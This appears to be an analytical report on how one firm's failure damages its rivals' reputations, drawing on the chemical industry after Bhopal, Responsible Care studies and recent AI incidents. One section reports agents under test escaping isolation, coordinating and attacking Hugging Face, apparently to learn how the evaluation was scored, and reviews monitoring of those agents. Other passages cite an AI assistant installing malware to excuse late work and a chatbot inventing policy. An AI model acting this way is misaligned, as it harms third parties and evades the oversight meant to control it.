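Across the whole 21 years, an accident with the average number of injuries, about 3.5, cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its value. So in the late 1980s, a company with no part in an accident could lose nearly as large a share of its value as the company at fault typically did. For each accident, roughly 150 companies were in the same line of business as the company at fault. Most were much smaller, but together they may well have lost more.

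The rise after Bhopal fits what people in the industry said at the time. Dan Bishop, who handled Monsanto's environmental communications, complained that every chemical incident had become a national story and even a minor spill could reach the front page.

The fall after 1990 is harder to explain. Barnett and King found that, after 1990, members of Responsible Care lost at least as much as non-members when another company had an accident. They found no sign that membership reduced a company's losses by making investors trust it more.

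The effect of accidents at members' own plants changed in 1990. Before then, an accident at a member of the chemical trade association lowered other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. From 1990 the difference disappeared, and accidents at members may even have done slightly less harm than those at non-members. Barnett and King detected no significant change in the harm from accidents at non-members.

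Members were therefore paying for something that benefited the whole industry. A company outside the association avoided the cost of the programme, yet still lost less than before when a member's plant caught fire. Olson expected this kind of free riding to prevent such groups from forming, but the association held together. Barnett and King suggest that large chemical companies may have pressured smaller ones that supplied them, although they had only anecdotal evidence.

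### Did openness reassure outsiders?

Barnett and King credit rivals' smaller losses to the plant tours and other outreach that came with Responsible Care, which left outsiders with less to learn from each accident. The chemical industry's trade association also improved its emergency centre, which connected fire crews with experts on the chemicals they were facing.

One city manager who had toured a local Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, and called it "ludicrous" to expect the industry to be safe all the time. If investors and officials elsewhere had come to think the same way, each plant accident would have given them little reason to change their minds about the industry.

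Outreach is a plausible explanation, though Barnett and King did not measure it. It fits the pattern in share prices better than the idea of a badge, and better than successful lobbying, which should have made accidents at non-members less costly too.

Members might also have become safer, so that investors saw each accident as bad luck. Research on the programme's effect on pollution, which a later section examines, gives little support to this. Or the larger companies may have become better at public relations without the programme's help. Barnett and King found that accidents at larger companies did less harm to other companies, and they allowed for size in most of their calculations. But they could not allow for an improvement that members would have made anyway.

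More communication does not always help, either. Borah and Tellis found that advertisements apologising for a car recall harmed both the recalled brand and its rivals, because they drew more attention to the problem (University of Washington, 2015). They recommended answering people's questions and directing them to detailed information about the recall. Their findings suggest that the content of a message matters more than the amount of publicity.

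The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable of the three. If each accident produced a similar number of observations, the 4% from those years came from only about four accidents, so one unusual week on the stock market could have changed the estimate considerably. The late 1980s had perhaps 16 accidents and the 1990s more than 70, so the evidence that spillovers shrank in the 1990s is better than the evidence that they grew after Bhopal.

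The 30,751 observations are not independent, because several hundred companies' returns over the same five days reflect much of the same news. For a question about accidents, the effective sample size is closer to 92 than to 30,000.

Barnett and King could explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns, so their results would not reliably predict what a particular company will lose after the next accident. But most of what moves a share price in any week has nothing to do with accidents, so the average effect can still be real, even if it is small.

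Comparing one period with another is a more difficult problem, because Responsible Care was not the only change. For example, a federal programme that began in 1987 required plants, whether or not they belonged to the association, to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals. That could have made the public better informed without any help from the industry, but it would not easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member companies.

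Memories of Bhopal may also have faded, but when Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their calculations, it had no significant effect. Their result from comparing members with non-members also held when they allowed for anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. But they had no second industry that had suffered a similar disaster and founded no club, so they could not show how quickly investors would have calmed down anyway.

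Finally, the results measure investors' fears, not safety. Investors may have overreacted in the late 1980s and corrected themselves in the 1990s, or they may have been right to worry and then relaxed too soon.

### What makes a spillover large

Rivals lost most when the fault looked like a common practice. Lead paint appeared to be a problem with toys from China in general, and Volkswagen's software raised doubts about German car makers as a group. In the Dora case, by contrast, parents could see which products resembled the recalled ones, and companies whose products did not resemble them gained.

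Customers also need alternatives to switch to. In the toy poll, 45% of respondents said they would avoid toys from China, but hardly any preschool toys came from anywhere else. There was therefore no large group of trusted rivals to benefit, and sales of toys from other countries did not rise noticeably.

Rivals' losses also depend on how much attention a failure gets. After toy recalls, sales of similar toys fell measurably only if the recall had received at least ten news stories within a month. But all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the company involved. In the chemical industry, ordinary accidents cost other companies more after Bhopal had shown how bad an accident could be, and more still when an employee died.

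Air travel fits the earlier point that familiar dangers cause less alarm. In a 1988 study that Freedman and colleagues cite, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airline crashes had little or no effect on demand.

A company that deploys AI agents is therefore most at risk from a competitor's failure when the fault lies in a model they both use. The risk is lower when the fault lies in the competitor's own access settings, as long as customers can find that out. A competitor's small failure is also a greater risk after a disaster than before one.

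## Does one AI agent's failure cost other AI firms?

People who learn that one AI system has failed tend to expect other AI systems to fail too, and several experiments have measured how strongly. It is much less certain that other AI companies then lose money. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's competitors accepted new commitments but did not visibly lose customers or investors.

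### Experiments on judging one AI by another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly on mistakes by government agencies. In one, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

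The gap had a Cohen's d of 0.36, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If one participant were drawn at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. In most of the other experiments d was between 0.32 and 0.65, and at 0.65 the figure is 68%. This modest effect was about as large among 202 people with a computing background as in a nationally representative sample, and participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict it.

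Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that all algorithms are much alike. In one experiment, they told participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64 and was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person.

A company selling AI agents could rarely give that reassurance honestly. Many agents run on the same few models, so a customer who expects two of them to share a fault will sometimes be right.

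In another experiment, participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. They rated it at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person deciding alone. They had no evidence that the person would catch mistakes, which suggests that the promise of human oversight alone reassures people. A careless deployer can make that promise as easily as a careful one.

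Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the experiments cannot show how far that news changed anyone's mind. Some participants may have distrusted the Kentucky algorithm before they heard about the one in Arkansas. However, a general dislike of algorithms would not easily explain why the gap vanished when participants heard that algorithms differ.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that downloaded software onto its employer's computers. In one version, the job required the software. In the other, the software was malicious, and the assistant installed it so that the damage would excuse its late work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally in various ways.

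| Group that participants rated | After the ordinary download | After the malicious download | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (720 people)** | | | |
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| **Second experiment (684 people)** | | | |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

*Average ratings from Manoli and colleagues, from 1 (not at all likely to act immorally) to 7 (very likely).*

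In the second experiment, people's opinion of AIs in general worsened by about 40% as much as their opinion of the AI that had done the damage. When a human had done the damage, their opinion of humans in general did not worsen. This difference between AIs and humans was again modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

The "double standard" of the title depends on this second experiment, whose comparison is an odd way to judge an industry. "Humans in general" includes the participants and their loved ones, and few people would think worse of them all because of one bad office assistant. The first experiment compared chatbot assistants with human assistants, which is closer to comparing one trade with another. The spillover there was slightly larger for chatbots, but the difference could be due to chance. The results therefore support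 a shared reputation among AI products, but they don't show that it is stronger than in other industries, such as toy making. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly than humans in general.

The assistant in this story acts much like an AI agent, installing software and disrupting a business, but it does so on purpose. An agent that deletes a database during routine maintenance looks more like a faulty tool than a bad character. Manoli and colleagues also asked for ratings right after the story and did not test whether the effect lasted. They excluded the people who failed a question on whether the assistant was human or AI, about 18% of those recruited, but people skimming the news may be no more attentive than the people excluded.

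More recently, Dai, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026). Across four experiments in different settings, they found that people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a developer could limit the damage by showing that it has corrected a fault, which would also help its rivals.

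### When people blame the company instead

A news story can attribute the same failure to an algorithm, an employee or a company, and readers seem to generalize most from the failure when it is attributed to an algorithm. Longoni and colleagues told 299 participants that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline about OpenAI may therefore harm Anthropic less than one about AI agents.

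That inference needs some caution because participants who read about a brand mostly assumed that people had made the calculations. The experiment does not show what they would think of other brands if they knew the company's AI was at fault, as they would after most incidents with agents.

Longoni and colleagues also cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that a brand suffers less when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does, because people hold the algorithm less responsible. Together, the two findings would make free riding worse. In the earlier example of twenty deployers, the firm at fault bore 30 of each incident's cost and the others bore 70. If the public blames that firm less because an AI caused the harm, and becomes warier of other firms' AI, the 30 falls and the 70 rises, so each firm gains even less from taking precautions. But the findings come from separate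 experiments with different measures, and nobody has estimated both effects for the same incident.

People react differently when a human is visibly in charge. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a technician did a job well or badly. Among the 219 participants who read that the technician had AI support, failure lowered trust in the technician on all three measures but did not significantly change trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether trust fell significantly more for the technician than for the AI, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier result on human oversight. A deployer that keeps a person in charge may protect the reputation of AI by exposing its own employee to the blame.

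How the public explains a failure also depends on past crises. *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (Chang and Rim, 2026) reports two experiments that used invented companies and did not concern AI. Spillover to other companies was larger when participants learned that similar crises were common in the industry, because they then attributed the crisis to the whole system. It was smaller when the failing company had a history of such crises, because participants attributed the crisis to that company.

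For AI agents, this means that ten incidents at ten companies would hurt the industry more than ten incidents at one. It also suggests that a developer's second or third failure might hurt its rivals less than its first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious real incident so far involved OpenAI. In July 2026, some of the agents it was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot."

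Some of what followed concerned only OpenAI. In October, METR published a critical review of how OpenAI monitored its own agents as of late July, after testing the system with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. California sued the company on 16 November and, according to the Los Angeles Times, called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

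On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with the White House. All six must hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The other five companies had nothing to do with the break-in, but they will have to pay for audits that OpenAI's failure may have helped bring about. This expense resembles the Superfund fee on chemical producers more than a loss of trust.

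The scandal over OpenAI's test may have helped bring about the commitments, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Ten weeks is a plausible delay between the two, but officials had many other reasons to act. In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Models were also improving quickly. An administration worried about any of this could have asked for auditors even if OpenAI's test had gone to plan.

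### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October, before selling shares to the public for the first time. US law requires a prospectus to list the risks to the business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage that describes a reputation commons almost exactly. Anthropic warns that even if its own models do no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation. The passage also mentions public backlash and sweeping regulation, either of which could hurt Anthropic's business.

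Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If insurers drew the same conclusion after a disaster, they could withdraw cover from every developer, much as underwriters became reluctant to insure chemical operations after Bhopal.

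A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the danger is large. Companies include such warnings partly for legal protection, since a shareholder who loses money has a harder case if the company disclosed the risk. They also do not have to say how likely each risk is. Anthropic's risk section was unusually thorough, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A section that long would include even unlikely risks.

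The passage does show that the company considers the risk worth disclosing, which not every AI company would. When SpaceX, which develops the chatbot Grok, sold shares to the public earlier in 2026, its prospectus warned that offensive output from Grok might damage SpaceX's reputation. But Gizmodo noted that the prospectus did not focus on public feeling about AI in general.

Investors treat the large developers as comparable in at least one way. A research note by the data company PitchBook, *Anthropic* (2026), predicted that bad news about profit margins in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect how investors valued the other. A weak margin at one company is evidence about the economics of the whole industry, but a security failure may be evidence only about that company's security.

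### Signs that rivals lost little

Investors showed little sign of fear when Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November, three days after California sued OpenAI. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that they were about 45% above it by 4 December.

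The number of people using AI also kept growing. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total at the end of September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion over a similar period. Growth of this size, particularly at the company responsible for the break-in, would be surprising if the break-in had frightened many people away from AI.

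These figures rule out a collapse, but not a moderate loss. Suppose OpenAI lost 4% of its users because of the break-in. It would otherwise have had 1.25 billion users instead of 1.2 billion, and no one could detect that difference from figures published a year apart. Most of those users are people with a chatbot on their phone. A business deciding whether to give an agent access to its database has more reason to care about the incident. It may take longer to sign a contract, and no one would count it as a lost customer.

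The share offering has a similar problem. Investors had known about the break-in for four months, so the offer price already included any discount they wanted for it. The first-day rise shows that the bankers set the price below what buyers would pay, but not what buyers would have paid without the break-in.

An event study like those used for chemical accidents would not help much either. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did, but it has many other businesses. If AI agents made up 5% of a company's value and the break-in destroyed 4% of that part, the share price would fall by 0.2%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price changes.

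Opinion polls measure public feeling more directly, but people dislike AI companies for many reasons. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. The Anthropic prospectus lists this opposition as a separate risk. If a poll found that Americans trusted AI less in November than in June, the break-in would be one of several possible explanations, and perhaps a minor one.

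A company's own troubles can also be mistaken for spillover. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. In its prospectus, the company warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. A researcher who saw Anthropic's sales weaken in the autumn would have to separate the dispute's effect from any spillover. Competitors may have picked up some of the lost government work, which would hide any spillover on their sales.

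All these comparisons also lack an unaffected group of companies like the one in the Volkswagen study, because news of the Hugging Face break-in reached every AI company's customers at the same time.

### When an ordinary business's AI fails

State governments rarely take notice when an ordinary deployer's AI fails. The best collection of such cases is *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar AI applications. It classifies the damage from the deployer's point of view. Harm to the deployer's reputation was the most common kind of damage, and false information was the most common type of failure.

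Publicly reported cases overstate this because a chatbot that insults a customer makes headlines, while one that loses the company money by quoting a wrong price does not. *RealHarm* also records what happened to the deployer but not to its competitors. Individual cases give a better idea of who was blamed.

Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the passenger took the airline to a Canadian tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, placed the legal blame entirely on the airline as the chatbot's deployer, and ordered it to pay.

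In April 2025, an AI agent answering customer emails for Cursor invented a rule that each subscription worked on only one device. Here too, customers were angry with the company that had deployed the agent. Some announced that they were cancelling, and Cursor apologised. After the PocketOS deletion a year later, by contrast, the headlines were about Claude. The model maker seems to attract more attention when the agent does something that looks like its own decision, though a handful of well-known cases cannot establish a rule.

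One deployer's failure sometimes affects others. Longoni and colleagues describe how the retailer Best Buy hired a company called The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored customers' behaviour and limited what they could return. The algorithm wrongly barred many people from returning goods. The class action that followed named Best Buy and other retailers that had automated their refunds.

*Spillover Effects in Age of Gen AI* (2026) describes five types of crisis in which one organisation's use of generative AI harmed others in its sector. For example, in 2023 the magazine Sports Illustrated turned out to have published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and other media outlets then faced questions about who wrote theirs. Such collections include only crises that spread, so they cannot show how many affected only one organisation.

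The harm in both examples stayed within a single industry. The scandal at Sports Illustrated gave readers a reason to doubt other magazines, but not an airline's booking agent. An ordinary company that deploys AI may therefore share more of its reputation with its competitors, whether or not they use AI, than with AI users in other industries. A hospital has more reason to worry about another hospital's agent than about a delivery company's, even if all three run on the same model.

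### Cruise and Waymo

The clearest case of outsiders telling AI companies apart involves robotaxis, or driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2023, two companies were running them in San Francisco: General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

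Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 another California regulator allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco area.

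Riders also distinguished Waymo from Cruise. Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas. Some of this growth may have come from former Cruise customers, but most came from new cars and new cities.

Surveys suggest that the Cruise accident made little difference to what Americans in general thought of self-driving cars. In an annual survey of drivers by the motoring organisation AAA, the share who said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, a few months after the accident. The share had risen much more between 2022, when it was 55%, and early 2023, before the accident happened.

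The two companies were easy to judge separately for several reasons. Each built its own driving system and put its name on its cars. Each needed its own permit, so the regulator could punish one without punishing the other, and the state collected crash reports from both. Cruise also later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, which made the affair look like a problem with one company's management.

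AI agents have few of these features, and no regulator issues permits for them. The Cruise case shows that a spillover is avoidable when outsiders have good information about each company, but it is weaker evidence about an industry where they don't. The accident also wasn't a catastrophe. If a Cruise robotaxi had killed a group of schoolchildren, Waymo might have been taken off the road too, at least for a while.

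### How much other firms probably lose

Good evidence shows that people generalise from one AI's failure to other AIs, at least briefly and modestly. It is reasonable to expect a serious incident at one large developer to bring new obligations for the others, since the 2026 commitments fit that pattern and governments have treated other industries the same way. There is no good evidence yet that rival developers lose customers or value, and their business growth makes a very large loss unlikely. The case that one ordinary deployer's failure harms deployers in other industries is weaker still. Deployers that compete with one another or rely on the same supplier are more exposed to each other's failures.

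A better study would follow business customers instead of share prices or opinion. Companies that process payments can see when a business starts or cancels a subscription to an AI agent. Researchers could list every incident over two years that passed a fixed threshold of severity, before looking at any sales figures. For each one they would compare three groups of customers from two months before the incident to six months after:

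- customers of a competing agent that runs on the same model as the one that failed;
- customers of a competing agent that runs on a different model;
- customers of similar business software that does not use AI.

The third group would show how spending on software was changing anyway. If only the first group cancelled more often than the third, customers would be reacting to a shared fault. If both of the first two groups did, customers would have lost trust in agents generally. If cancellations fell and new subscriptions rose in the second group, rivals on other models would be gaining customers.

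The study would have to be large. Suppose 3% of customers normally cancel each month and an incident raises this to 3.3%. The researchers would need about 52,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also need dozens of incidents, because all the customers who hear about one incident are reacting to the same news.

Some incidents get little coverage only because they happen in the same week as an election or an earthquake. Comparing them with equally serious incidents in quiet weeks would show how much of other AI firms' losses comes from publicity. Researchers would have to track new laws and insurance terms separately, since a customer who keeps paying for one company's agent may still face a higher premium because another company's agent failed.

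## Did the chemical industry's programme make plants safer?

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up after Bhopal, is one of the most closely studied attempts by competitors to protect a shared reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered other chemical companies' share prices less than before, but share prices do not measure plant safety. Several economists have since studied pollution and accidents directly. Responsible Care very probably did not make its members cleaner than similar companies. It may have prevented some accidents in the 1990s, though probably far fewer than the best-known estimate suggests.

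### What members had to do

The trade association wanted its members to perform better on safety and the environment, and the public to think better of them as a result. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), employees' health, transport, and how suppliers and customers handled products.

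These rules covered procedures, and each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by designing a cleaner production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. Pressure on slow members came mostly from their peers, an approach that one member of the association's board called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* describes quarterly regional meetings at which chief executives of leading firms pressed the slow ones to comply.

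The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado repeat that it had never expelled a company in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), but their source dates from 2000. Twenty-one state legislators later urged it to expel three makers of flame retardants they accused of breaking the programme's rules, according to *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

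Members had to make their safety and environmental policies public, and a former president of the association had invited people to "track us." In 1992 the Public Interest Research Groups (PIRG), a network of American campaign groups, tested this by calling 192 members' plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. Six years later, PIRG called 187 plants with seven basic questions. At 72 of them, callers could not reach anyone who would answer, according to its report *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998). Plants that didn't answer may still have been safe, but members could break one of the easiest promises to keep without any penalty.

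In 1996, between the two telephone surveys, the association introduced voluntary reviews in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's management systems. The reviewers did not look for legal violations or measure plant emissions.

### Outside auditors from 2005

By 2002 the law already required most of what the programme asked for. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of its activities by then, up from 13% in 1988. Outsiders gave the programme little support, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

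The association responded by making third-party certification compulsory. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors, pass their first audit by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. According to Quality Digest, the proposal had caused intense argument among members, some of whom feared "a more robotic process focused on paperwork rather than ethics." At around this time, a smaller trade association for chemical manufacturers stopped requiring Responsible Care and started its own programme, as PharmTech reported in *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program*.

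To get a certificate, a company has to show that it has a system for setting goals, working towards them and reviewing the results, and that it is making progress. It doesn't have to bring its emissions or accidents below any particular level.

The auditors don't visit every plant, either. SRI Quality System Registrar's *Responsible Care*, an auditing firm's page for prospective clients, states that a company must certify its headquarters and a fraction of its sites. That fraction seems small, judging by the association's own numbers. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) counts more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004, and the 2025 edition, *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers*, counts nearly 1,200 member facilities under the audit scheme. If membership has stayed roughly the same size, that is fewer than two audits per facility in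 over 20 years. Auditing every facility every three years would have taken about 8,000 audits.

### Why it is hard to compare members with other companies

Comparing the programme's members with other chemical companies can mislead, because companies chose whether to join and those that did were different from the start. King and Lenox found that members in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than other companies, even allowing for plant size and line of business. This is adverse selection, in which worse performers tend to join a club because they gain most from its good name.

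In the raw figures, members' plants had more serious accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 1.59 a year per 100 members' plants, compared with 1.12 per 100 other plants. However, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* reports that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year for members during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for everyone else.

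When the same two economists adjusted for the kind of company that joined, they reached the opposite conclusions, estimating that membership prevented accidents and increased pollution. Their results therefore depend heavily on how they made that adjustment.

They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more or less likely to join the programme but don't otherwise affect the outcome. These factors work roughly like a lottery, because they move some companies into the programme for reasons unrelated to how safe the companies are.

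Suppose a new law on air pollution affects some companies heavily and others hardly at all. Of the heavily affected companies, 60% join the programme, compared with 40% of the rest. Their plants have 1.0 accidents a year per 100, and the other companies' plants have 1.2. If the law can influence accidents only by persuading companies to join, then

effect of joining = difference in accidents ÷ difference in share that joined = −0.2 ÷ 0.2 = −1

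By this estimate, joining prevents one accident a year per 100 plants. The division also magnifies any mistake. If the law itself prevented 0.1 accidents per 100 plants, perhaps because companies replaced old equipment, then joining accounted for only the other 0.1. After the division, its true effect would be 0.5, half the estimate. Real studies use more elaborate models, but they have the same weakness.

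The later studies of certification relied mainly on difference-in-differences, the method used to study the Volkswagen scandal. If accidents at members' plants fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per 100 after 2005, and those at other plants fell from 0.7 to 0.5, researchers would attribute only 0.1 of the 0.3 fall at members' plants to certification. Permanent differences between the two groups don't bias this estimate, but it will be wrong if their accident rates would have changed by different amounts without certification.

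### Pollution fell, but not because of the programme

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the plants' compulsory reports to the federal register of toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and checked whether it was improving relative to similar plants.

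The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members sped up, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of these, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

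Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected that King and Lenox had estimated plants' sizes in earlier years partly from the plants' own reports of how much their output had changed. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should have reported 0.8, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that it might have reported 8 or 80. They used employment records for each plant instead.

The study used the circumstances of a company's other plants as instruments. If local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care takes less extra work, because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nobody in Louisiana has asked for any change. For companies with a single plant, the study used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

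Their 2013 version covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, and its pollution relative to size by 15.1%, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining set a typical plant back by nearly four years.

This estimate would be wrong if pressure in New Jersey directly affected pollution in Louisiana. Dow's engineers might apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, but that would make the programme look more effective than it was, so it cannot explain the increase. Dow might also spend its whole clean-up budget in New Jersey, or move its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Pollution in Louisiana would then rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the estimate would wrongly include that rise in the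 programme's effect.

The estimated size of the increase also varies. In their earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7 to 9% in some calculations and no clear effect in others. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox. That makes it hard to believe that the programme reduced its members' pollution, but the 15.9% increase is much less certain than the lack of a reduction.

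### How many accidents did it prevent?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran took their accident data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. Employers had to report any accident that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. The 2,963 plants in the study had 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001.

The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which the law required companies to control strictly. A company with a high share had to install those controls anyway, so it could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and gain good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes before they leave a plant does not stop a worker from falling or a reactor from overheating.

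On that assumption, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. The table shows the estimates beside the actual accident rates.

| Accidents a year per 100 plants | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated | Members without the programme, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
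| Fires, explosions, leaks and breaches related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

*Figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran.*

The last column implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other companies' plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but such a large difference is hard to believe. The second row is even less believable. Fires, explosions, leaks and breaches of the codes are a subset of all serious accidents, so there cannot be 6.70 of them for every 4.31 accidents in total. The figures are inconsistent because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and the inconsistency suggests that the estimates are very imprecise.

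The standard significance tests point to the same conclusion. The effect on all accidents was significant only at the 10% level, a looser threshold than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at 10%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used matching, which compared each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme. They found that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of about 30% relative to the members' actual rate. They estimate that this reduction would still avoid roughly $180 million in losses a year. But matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. It would overstate the programme's effect if well-managed companies were more likely to join, and understate it if members handled more dangerous chemicals than the data showed.

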